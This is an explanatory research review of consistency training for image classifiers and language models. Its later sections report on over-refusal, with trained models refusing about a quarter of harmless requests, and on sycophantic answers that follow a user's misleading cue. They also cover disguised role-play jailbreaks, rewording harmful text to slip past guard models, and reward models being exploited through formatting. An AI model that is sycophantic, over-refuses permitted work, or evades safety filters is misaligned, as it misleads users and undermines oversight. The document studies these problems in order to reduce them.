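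The consistency penalty raised accuracy, averaged over three kinds of transformation, by 0.07 to 1.32 points on all four datasets and with both networks. It also reduced disagreement on the generated pictures from between 0.18 and 0.77 to less than 0.001. Making predictions agree almost perfectly across these transformations therefore raised accuracy by about half a point on average, so lack of invariance can't have been the main cause of the remaining errors.

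The penalty helped less when the generator was worse. Dimnaku and colleagues measured generator quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. On cars, the baseline without a penalty reached 91.11% accuracy. With the penalty, accuracy was 92.13% at an FID of 5.3, 91.59% at 14.5 and 91.09% at 30.8, where the benefit had disappeared.

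These results don't show that the generated pictures were necessary, because the experiment never applied the penalty to the real photographs. The semantic variants were also hand-written, as in the studies on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Generated variants can also help without any matching or penalty. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) added edited chest X-rays to a classifier's training set as ordinary labelled data and found that its causal editing methods helped more than simpler generation. When many of the scans had labels, edited versions of existing scans also did better than entirely new ones. The paper attributes this to the edited scans being more realistic.

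None of these experiments runs a direct test, which would generate changes of weather, make-up or background, then train the same classifier three times, once with those variants as labelled data, once with a consistency penalty, and once with both.

### Generated images or more real ones?

Someone who can generate images might be able to collect more photographs instead. Geiping and colleagues measured how many extra photographs it would take to match the benefit of hand-written augmentation. With 50,000 photographs from CINIC-10, a varied mix of transformations improved accuracy as much as adding about 100,000 photographs. The benefit of this mix fell quickly as the training set grew, because it produces many unrealistic pictures. Horizontal flips alone helped less at first but remained useful up to about 350,000 photographs.

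For generated images, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, fitted a formula to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Their generator learned only from the classifier's own training photographs, so it had no outside information. If n is the number of those photographs and r the number of real ones to add, the equivalent number of generated images is

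n × 0.88^(n/5,000) × (2.53^(r/n) − 1).

If you start with 5,000 photographs, adding 5,000 real ones helps about as much as adding 6,700 generated ones, and adding 10,000 real ones helps about as much as adding 23,800 generated ones. Each further generated image therefore helps less. The paper's formula is only a rough guide, because if you start with 25,000 photographs, it implies that about 20,200 generated images can replace 25,000 real ones. This contradicts the paper's statement that real images are always worth more.

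Generators trained on outside data can do better, but the comparison then has to account for that data. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with real photographs retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data. On a test of recognizing aircraft types, the generated images raised accuracy by up to 7.1 points and the retrieved photographs by 17.7.

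More recent results are mixed. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026), a classifier trained only on generated images beat one trained on the real photographs, but it needed three times as many images. DINOv2 or DINOv3, networks themselves trained on very large photo collections, guided the generator. When the generator received only the category names, the classifier reached at most 68.5%, far below the one trained on real photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer text-to-image models often put the main object in the centre of a blurred or plain background, which gives a classifier little variety to learn from. Detailed captions made the images more varied and improved the classifiers.

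All four of these studies of generated images use new images rather than variants of a particular photograph, and more photographs from the same source don't necessarily vary the nuisance factor. More pictures of boats on blue water won't teach a network to recognize a boat in a car park. Similarly, when Geiping and colleagues tested networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures, strong hand-written augmentation helped more than any number of undamaged photographs from the original source.

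### Computation and tuning

A penalty needs predictions for at least two versions of each picture, while ordinary augmentation often uses a single random variant. Botev and colleagues point out that comparing the predictions adds no computation if training already includes several variants per picture. The penalty can also save computation. In Yang and colleagues' tests, training with the penalty and one variant processed two pictures per example and gave higher accuracy than augmentation with 15 variants, which processed 16.

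*Generative Hints* takes more computation than the baseline. After each ordinary update, the program generates a new picture for every real one, alters it and makes another update. The network therefore processes about three pictures for every one in the baseline, and Dimnaku and colleagues didn't give the baseline extra training to compensate.

Tuning the penalty's weight can take more compute than applying the penalty, because testing each weight requires a complete training run. In Yang and colleagues' first experiment, two of the four positive weights they tried did worse than augmentation. Botev and colleagues kept the weight at 1 and improved all three networks, although they searched separately for the best learning rate and length of training in each setup. Dimnaku and colleagues chose 1 for one network and 50 for another, but on cars every weight from 1 to 100 beat the baseline.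 The penalty is probably easier to tune when it is added to augmentation, because if it replaces augmentation, a low weight leaves the variants almost unused.

Averaging a network's predictions over several crops of each test picture can also improve accuracy. Botev and colleagues found that this added about two points or more. But they used eight crops per picture on ImageNet, so each prediction takes about eight times as much compute, while a consistency penalty adds no compute after training.

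The time needed to generate variants depends heavily on the method. Roschewitz and colleagues produced more than a million mammograms in under seven hours on one consumer graphics card, or about 40 per second, and considered this negligible compared with contrastive training. The slowest face editor in Bender and Morik's comparison took 50 seconds per image, so a million variants would take about 19 months on one processor. Generation takes the same time whether the variants are used as labelled examples or in a penalty.

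## Can language models be trained to ignore differences in wording?

Training on reworded inputs usually makes a language model's answers more consistent, and often more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from small models that choose from a short list of answers or score a text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on generated variants as ordinary extra data with training it on the same variants with a consistency penalty, a comparison that the image research lacks. The penalty improved results on altered text but made them somewhat worse on unaltered text.

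### Making variants of a text

Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back. Xie and colleagues used French, and drew words at random according to the translator's probabilities instead of searching for the most likely sentence, because they found that variety mattered. Wu and colleagues translated text into Spanish and back five times.

Back-translation gives little control over which words are kept, which is a problem when the label depends on a keyword. To sort encyclopedia entries by topic, Xie and colleagues therefore replaced only words that carry little information about the topic.

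Language models can also generate paraphrases. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) had two commercial models reword multiple-choice questions, with instructions not to change the answer options. The prompt included the options and the correct answer to show what the new wording had to preserve.

A change of prompt format keeps the content and alters the frame around it. One template might ask whether the first of two sentences implies the second, with the answers "yes" and "no". Another might ask whether the second sentence is "true" or "false" given the first. Each template works for a whole dataset, so this method needs no generative model. (Adding a user's opinion to the prompt is a separate case, which the next section covers.)

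### Does the new version mean the same?

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "An animal is asleep on the sofa", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the animal could be a cat. If two sentences entail each other, they are true in exactly the same situations.

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used this as a filter. Their checker M was a classifier trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model paraphrased a sentence h, and they kept the paraphrase h′ only if

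M(h, h′) = M(h′, h) = entailment.

They repeated this until each sentence had five accepted paraphrases. Two people then looked at 100 pairs and judged 99% of them equivalent.

The same experiment exposed a weakness in the checkers. If a passage entails h, and h entails h′, then the passage must entail h′. Arakelyan and colleagues took examples that a checker had got right and replaced h with paraphrases that the checker had just accepted. The checker often changed its verdict on the passage. On text similar to the training data, at least one of the five paraphrases changed the verdict for 12.9% of examples, averaged over six checkers. On other datasets, the average was 23.7%. The human ratings suggest that the paraphrases were mostly fine and the new verdicts wrong. Still, a program this sensitive to wording will sometimes accept bad paraphrases and reject good ones.

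Two-way entailment also tests only whether sentences are true in the same situations, so it can accept a paraphrase that changes the tone. That would be a mistake if the task were to judge how enthusiastic a film review is. Questions and commands are neither true nor false, so the test doesn't apply to them directly.

For back-translated text, Wu and colleagues instead required a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares the lists. The score measures how close two texts are, so two questions could pass even if they differed by one crucial word, such as "open" in one and "closed" in the other.

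Another option is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this with Qwen 1.5 4B, a small model that had also written the paraphrases. They tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting pairs rated 4 or more as equivalent. The model's "yes" answers were right 64% of the time and covered 57% of the equivalent pairs. When they accepted only "yes" answers that the model gave with a probability of at least 0.98, 92% were right, but these covered only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. They describe this stricter filter as optional.

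One example pair is "Don't let anyone in." and "Prevent any unauthorized access." The second lets authorized people in, so the instructions differ in meaning. A safety-scoring model gave them 0.21 and 0.90. Consistency training reduced the scores to 0.12 and 0.44, but some of the original difference in scores may have been justified.

To show that the paraphrases are good, Choi reports that a model answered the original and reworded questions about equally well on average. However, the final dataset contains only questions that the same model answered better in some versions than in others. This filter favors questions where the model is truly sensitive to wording, but also those where a paraphrase changed what was being asked.

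### Film reviews with 20 labels

Xie and colleagues published the best-known early result in 2019. They trained a classifier to decide whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative, using only 20 labelled reviews and a large number of unlabelled ones. For the unlabelled reviews, they penalized differences between the classifier's predictions for a review and for its back-translated version.

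The best classifier had an error rate of 4.20%, compared with 4.32% for the best earlier system, which used 25,000 labelled reviews. But the new classifier started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. The table shows the error rate for four starting points, each with the same 20 labels.

| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
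| Random network | 43.27% | 25.23% |
| Smaller BERT | 18.40% | 5.45% |
| Larger BERT | 11.72% | 4.78% |
| Larger BERT, further trained on unlabelled text like the reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% |

Without consistency training, the strongest starting point had an error rate of 6.50%. The penalty removed about a third of those errors, a much smaller gain than it appears from the comparison with 25,000 labels. On Yelp business reviews with five possible ratings, the penalty lowered the error rate only from 32.39% to 32.08%, using the same starting point and 2,500 labels. The larger BERT had an error rate of 29.32% when trained on 650,000 labels.

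The baseline used neither the unlabelled reviews nor the variants in this stage of training, so the table doesn't compare a penalty with ordinary augmentation. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) isolates part of the effect by applying the penalty only to the labelled texts. This gave 20% to 48% of the possible improvement on film, business and product reviews, so most of the gain came from the unlabelled text.

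The same follow-up found that replacing random words worked as well as back-translation on these reviews, or better. Xie and colleagues had found back-translation better in one test on Yelp, with an error rate of 41.35% against 43.38% for random replacement. A review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, so a classifier can probably still identify that opinion after a few words are replaced. On scientific text, back-translation lowered the F1 score by 7.5 points compared with training on labeled examples alone, probably because the translation models had not been trained on scientific writing. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's assigned labels that are correct and the share of true cases it finds.

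### Using the majority answer as the target

When a model gives different answers to different wordings of the same question, training it with a consistency penalty requires some way to choose which answer it should learn. An earlier method, swarm distillation, trains the model so that its prediction for each wording matches its predictions for the others. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Flip-Flop Consistency* that this pulls each prediction towards the average of all of them.

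Suppose five prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Swarm distillation would move the predictions toward their average, 0.54. If "yes" is correct, this would make three fairly good predictions less certain. Flip-Flop Consistency's target is the average of the most confident predictions on the majority side, which is 0.85 if it uses the top two.

The method needs no correct labels to compute its loss. With ten prompt formats for a yes-or-no question, a training step works like this:

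1. The model answers in every format. If neither answer wins more than half of the votes, the program skips the question.
2. Suppose seven formats give "yes". The program treats "yes" as the correct label for all ten and computes the ordinary loss. Hejabi and colleagues call this consensus cross-entropy.
3. It ranks the seven "yes" formats by how far "yes" is ahead of the next-best answer, and picks the most confident ones, for example the top three.
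4. A KL penalty pulls the other seven formats towards the average prediction of those three. These seven include the four less confident "yes" formats as well as the three that gave "no". The penalty has more weight when they are further behind.
5. A small Jensen-Shannon penalty makes the three confident predictions more alike.

If all ten formats agree with enough confidence, the program skips step 4 and applies the penalty in step 5 to all ten.

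Hejabi and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 formats each. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, choose the best ending for a text, work out what a pronoun refers to, and decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They measured agreement as the chance that the model gives the same answer to a question in two randomly chosen formats. For example, if the model answers "yes" in seven formats and "no" in three, agreement is 53%.

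For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, average agreement rose by 11.62 points, from 66.9% to 78.5%. The F1 score rose by 8.94 points, from 47.5 to 56.5, and its standard deviation across formats fell by 3.29 points. Swarm distillation raised F1 by only 1.40 points and slightly lowered agreement. Results were similar for a Llama model of the same size, which gained 14.21 points in agreement and 7.98 in F1.

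Most of this improvement came from the majority vote. Training with step 2 alone raised agreement by 11.68 points and F1 by 8.36. The loss in step 2 does not compare predictions, so the step resembles data augmentation, except that the label comes from a vote. The penalties in steps 4 and 5 added about half a point of F1 and did not raise agreement, so the experiment is better evidence for training on majority answers than for penalizing disagreement.

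The gains partly carried over to formats that the model had not seen in training. Hejabi and colleagues tested this on four datasets. They trained on five formats, or on ten where there were enough, and held out another five. Both F1 and agreement generally improved on the held-out formats. More training formats usually helped, though going from five to ten slightly lowered performance on one dataset. The held-out formats came from the same public collection as the training formats and left the content of each question unchanged, so this doesn't test new paraphrases of the question itself.

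Training on one dataset also helped on others. F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairs of training and test datasets, and agreement rose in 64. However, Hejabi and colleagues left out three datasets as training sources because the method had worked poorly on them, which makes the average look better.

They also checked whether the model had simply stopped distinguishing between inputs. On the four datasets where this check was easiest to interpret, the internal representations of examples with the same label moved closer together, while those of examples with different labels stayed as far apart as before or moved slightly further apart.

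The training loss uses no labels, but the researchers used labelled validation data to choose which version of each model to keep. They also set the loss weights separately for each dataset. Someone without any labels couldn't choose a version this way and would have little basis for setting the weights.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps if a model is right more often than not and its mistakes differ between formats. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time in each of five formats, and its mistakes are independent across formats. The majority answer is then correct 68% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time in each format, the majority answer is correct 32% of the time. Because the same model answers in every format, its mistakes are not independent, and a vote corrects fewer of them than this calculation suggests.

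Hejabi and colleagues measured how good the majority answers were before training. A majority existed for 93.9% of validation questions, and these answers had an average F1 of 59.5. The table compares this with the effect of training on five of the datasets, using the Qwen model.

| Dataset | F1 of majority answers | F1 before and after | Agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 89.2 | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2% → 97.3% |
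| RTE (entailment) | 83.1 | 77.9 → 81.6 | 85.1% → 93.4% |
| HellaSwag (text endings) | 37.8 | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9% → 77.0% |
| WSC (pronouns) | 38.7 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3% → 75.2% |
| WiC (word senses) | 1.2 | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0% → 87.0% |

WiC is the clearest failure. The formats produced a majority answer for 99.6% of questions, but those answers were almost useless, with an F1 of 1.2. The model probably answered "no" nearly every time, so it rarely recognized when a word had the same sense in both sentences. Training then made the answers slightly more consistent and slightly worse. With the Llama model, agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, while F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

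Skipping questions without a majority doesn't prevent this, because the model was wrong in the same way in almost every format. A few dozen labelled examples would have revealed the problem.

Poor majority answers don't always lead to a poor result. On HellaSwag, F1 doubled even though the majority answers were barely better than the model's ordinary ones. Perhaps the mistakes were scattered enough that the model could still learn from the correct answers, but Hejabi and colleagues don't test this.

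### Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions

Choi's method adds paraphrases to fine-tuning and has the model compare wordings in its written reasoning, instead of penalizing disagreement in the loss. Each question tests general knowledge or mathematics and has an original wording and two generated paraphrases. The model is fine-tuned on the original and a paraphrase, with instructions to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase with the same meaning, and check that it would choose the same option for both.

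To measure consistency, Choi computes the model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question and takes the standard deviation. Choi reports the average on a logarithmic scale, which is converted back to percentage points in the table. A lower standard deviation means more consistent accuracy.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: spread | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: spread |
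|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

All three models became more accurate and more consistent in general knowledge. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

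These results don't show how much the paraphrases contributed. Choi compares each fine-tuned model with the original model, and fine-tuning on the unaltered questions might also have raised accuracy and consistency. Llama's improvement is particularly hard to interpret because Choi kept only questions on which the same model was inconsistent. Its starting spread was therefore unusually high, and almost any further training could have reduced it.

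Larger models without this fine-tuning were more consistent than smaller models with it. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B had a spread of 10.7 points, compared with 16.2 for the fine-tuned 8B model. The larger Mistral and Qwen models also had a lower spread than the smaller, fine-tuned ones.

*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2025) also only adds reworded questions to the training data, and reports better results on logic and arithmetic across different wordings. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) first trains the model on reworded instructions, then trains it to tell better responses from worse ones, using rewards derived from the model's own judgements.

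### Models that screen text for harm

A guard model estimates the probability that a language model's response is safe. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models, two sizes each of LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. One gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." but 0.41, which counts as unsafe, to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations."

At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for less than 1% of the responses that a model had confidently rated safe. For responses it had confidently rated unsafe, the rate was between 36% and 75%, depending on the model. Someone could therefore often get harmful content past the filter by rewording it.

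Pinneri and Louizos's training method uses no safety labels. It computes one target score for each group of paraphrases and penalizes the average distance between the individual scores and that target. Suppose five paraphrases have scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90. The target could be the mean, 0.41, or the median, 0.20, but Pinneri and Louizos prefer a rule that depends on the shape of the distribution. Here most scores are low and a few are much higher, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.15. If most scores are high and a few are much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are spread roughly evenly around the middle, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

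Using the mean made the models very consistent, but they tended to rate everything as safer, and their accuracy on a separate safety test fell slightly. The larger models no longer confidently rated any of the original responses as unsafe. The rule based on the shape of the distribution lowered the average rate of changed verdicts in all six models. For example, the rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger LLaMA Guard and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma. Accuracy rose by between one and three points in five models and was almost unchanged in the sixth. Both ShieldGemma models were still right only about 49% of the time, so the smaller one was not a good filter even though it had become very consistent.

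The rule is not cautious when most scores are high and a few are low. If four versions of a response look safe and the fifth contains a slur, the rule treats the fifth score as an outlier and trains the model to raise it. This is one reason the weak meaning check matters so much here.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested paraphrases in styles that were absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After training, verdicts on responses that a model confidently rated unsafe changed less often in all six models. But verdicts on responses confidently rated safe changed more often in three of the six, and in the larger Granite Guardian the rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Training also changes which responses a model rates confidently, so the figures before and after may cover different responses.

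### Is a penalty better than adding paraphrases?

The most direct comparison comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train language models to produce answers with high scores, so if a reward model reacts to wording, a language model can learn to exploit this. Wu and colleagues found an example in a test where every correct maths solution put the final answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, a leading reward model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%.

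They then trained a reward model in three ways. Let s be the score that people gave an answer, r the model's score for the original wording and r′ its score for a paraphrase. Ordinary training minimizes (r − s)². The other two methods use the same paraphrases:

- Data augmentation minimizes (r − s)² + (r′ − s)².
- The consistency penalty minimizes (r − s)² + 10(r − r′)².

When the penalty's weight is as large as 10, a model can lower its loss by making a correct score worse to match the paraphrase's score, as could happen with the smile detector. Augmentation doesn't create this incentive, because its loss doesn't include a term for agreement.

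The table shows how often each reward model preferred the better of two answers, first with the original text and then with altered text.

| Type of question | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 93.0% / 80.8% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 67.5% / 54.6% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 79.8% / 72.6% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
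| Maths and coding | 86.6% / 65.9% | 85.2% / 67.0% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

The penalty beat augmentation in all four categories on altered text, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, but did worse in all four on the original text, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. Ordinary training did best on safety questions, for both altered and original text. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

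The altered text included typing errors, extra quotation marks and misleading comments in code, none of which appeared in training. These changes account for the penalty's advantage. On paraphrases alone, the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy more than augmentation in the two chat categories, but less in the other two. The penalty also had an adjustable weight, unlike augmentation, so the comparison may favour the penalty slightly.

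Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from a language model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as the judge, preferred the answers chosen by the reward model with the penalty to those chosen by the ordinary one in up to 59% of cases. It had also written the training paraphrases, so its preferences may have been similar to that reward model's. The test didn't include the reward model trained with augmentation.

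Other tests of a penalty found little or no benefit. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added one to a classifier that sorts users' requests by purpose. Accuracy fell from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within the noise. On a second dataset, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The classifier's contrastive training already grouped requests with the same purpose, which may have left little for the penalty to improve. The variants came from swapping, deleting and repeating words, so some had probably lost the original meaning.

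*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a penalty on a model that controls a robot from written instructions. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot's success rate was 2.8 points lower on paraphrases than on the standard instructions. With a weight of 0.1, it was 1.2 points higher. Both estimates come from 250 paired trials and are uncertain by more than five points either way, so the experiment couldn't have detected a benefit of the size Wu and colleagues found.

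### Comparing longer answers

When a model writes its own answers to two versions of a prompt, the answers may differ in length and word order. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) studies a penalty called PPCL, which averages the model's word probabilities over each whole answer and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two averages. Averaging makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it discards the order of the words, so "Alice owes Bob money" and "Bob owes Alice money" could have almost the same average. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) applies PPCL to every pair of prompt templates, which makes 45 pairs for ten templates.

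Reinforcement learning can reward agreement between finished answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) has a model answer each paraphrase of a question several times, and rewards each answer for its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases. The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. When correct answers are available, the method also rewards accuracy. Without the accuracy reward, a model could earn a high reward by giving every paraphrase the same vague reply.

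*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) objects that most methods treat the whole output as one unit, and instead looks for the parts that change when the prompt does. Two answers about a medicine might be identical except for the dose, and a similarity score for the whole text would barely reflect the difference.

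## Can language models be trained to ignore misleading cues in a prompt?

Several training methods make language models much less likely to follow misleading cues in a prompt. The effect is strongest for cues like those used in training, and it is often much weaker for a new kind of cue or for the same cue in another part of the prompt. A clean prompt is a request without the cue, and a cued prompt is the same request with an added cue that should not change the answer. For example, a clean prompt might ask "Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury", and the cued prompt might add "I'm fairly sure it's A, but what do you think?" A sycophantic model answers B to the clean prompt and A to the cued prompt.

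### Where the cues come from

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of misleading cue on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial language model. They trained the model on only one, in which a user suggests an answer. GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote 64 slightly different versions of the suggestion, which appeared at different points in the prompt. Training with these varied wordings reduced the influence of the other eight cues by 37% on average, compared with 20% for training with one fixed wording.

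Most of the other cues come from templates. One template adds an irrelevant fact about the first letter of an option. Another inserts a wrong answer as if it were the model's own earlier reply. A third gives worked examples in which a black square marks each correct option, followed by a question with the square beside a wrong option. A template can't supply a plausible argument for a wrong answer, so Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, had the language model Gemma 4 31B write those arguments.

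Unlike a paraphrase, an added cue leaves the question's wording unchanged, so researchers don't have to check that the question still means the same thing. But they still assume that the cue contains no real evidence about the answer.

### Training on the answer to the clean prompt

Chua and colleagues call their method bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt, usually after reasoning step by step.
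2. A program adds a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. The model trains on the cued prompt, with its own answer from step 1 as the target.

Step 3 computes the ordinary loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) of the target. The method needs no correct answers, so the model also learns to repeat any mistakes it made on the clean prompt.

Step 2 picks an option at random, so the cue is sometimes right. If the cue were always wrong, the model could learn to rule out whatever the user suggests, but Chua and colleagues want the model's answer to be independent of the cue.

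The training data combined 10,000 cued examples, half with written reasoning and half without, with 10,000 general instructions paired with the model's own answers. A control model was trained on its own answers to prompts without cues. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model gave the wrong answer that the cue pointed to than the original model did by chance. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows the share of answers that changed.

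| Cue | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Planted earlier answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Examples of bets whose outcomes mislead | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
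| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The influence of the trained cue fell by 86% on questions from datasets not used in training. On the untrained cues, about a third of the improvement also appeared in the control, so that third came from further training on the model's own answers rather than from the cues.

BCT helped least with arguments and with the order of options. Chua and colleagues suggest that a model copies flawed reasoning steps from an argument, whereas most other cues just draw it towards one option. The order of options adds no text that a model could learn to ignore, and there is no clean version of the prompt because the options have to appear in some order.

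Training against cues did not make the model less sensitive to rewording. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each question, then checked them by hand. The entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when they vary more across paraphrases, was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, whether or not the training data contained cues.

The training had small side effects on most tests. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control's accuracy fell slightly further. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake, apparently because the model ignored text that it needed.

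### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed activation consistency training (ACT) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. ACT compares the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its answers. For each token, a language model keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer updates. As in an image classifier, identical activations lead to identical predictions.

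Before training, the researchers tested this idea by patching. They recorded the model's activations on a clean prompt and copied them into the model at every layer and position while it processed the cued prompt. Patching raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, avoided the user's suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%, which suggested that training should match activations at all layers.

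Patching requires the clean prompt, which isn't available when a real user includes a cue. ACT therefore trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. The loss is

average over layers ℓ and matching tokens t of ‖h(cued) − h₀(clean)‖².

Here h is the list of activations in the model being trained, and h₀ is the list in the original model. The activations for the clean prompt are a fixed target, so training changes only the activations for the cued prompt.

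Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues matched every position, so they matched only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. If the user says "I think it's A" before the question, this run includes the whole question and its options. The cue can still affect how the model processes those tokens, and the loss trains the model to prevent this. If the cue comes last, the run may contain only the few formatting tokens that end every prompt, so the loss provides much less training signal.

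After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, an improvement less than half as large as the one from patching. Patching also replaced the activations of the cue itself, which ACT does not target.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger commercial model. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on the same general-knowledge test, MMLU, without cues. "Fresh" targets are the model's own answers to clean prompts, and "stale" targets are the answers Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

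| Model | Original | ACT | BCT, fresh targets | Stale targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

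BCT and ACT both improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points and mostly preserved their general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed few misleading cues even before training. BCT improved it by 3.2 points, while ACT's 0.7-point gain was within the margin of error and its general knowledge score fell by 2.5 points.

Stale targets harmed the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most. After it trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its general-knowledge score fell by 24 points and it followed misleading cues more often than before. Fresh targets avoid this because they are never worse than the model's current answers.

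Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which makes the clean answer more likely and the model's answer to the cued prompt less likely. It scored highest of the methods they tried on Gemma 2 2B, at 72.0%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 86.0% to 73.0%.

The cues in these experiments always pointed to a wrong option, in both training and testing. The table therefore can't show whether a model ignores suggestions or has learned to reject them.

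### Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

A model may refuse a harmful request made plainly but comply when the same request is disguised, for instance as part of a role-play. Irpan and colleagues treated the plain request as the clean prompt and the disguised one as the cued prompt. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the first and complied with the second, so the target was always a refusal. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model.

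The next table shows averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two tests of disguised harmful requests and two tests of harmless requests. The stale targets here came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT, fresh targets | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Stale targets | 12.6% | 85.1% |
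| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT gave by far the better protection, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. These requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so refusals should be rarer in ordinary use. The test included only 191 of them, so the margin of error is six to nine points. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers to the training data would reduce unnecessary refusals, but they left such examples out to compare the methods on their own.

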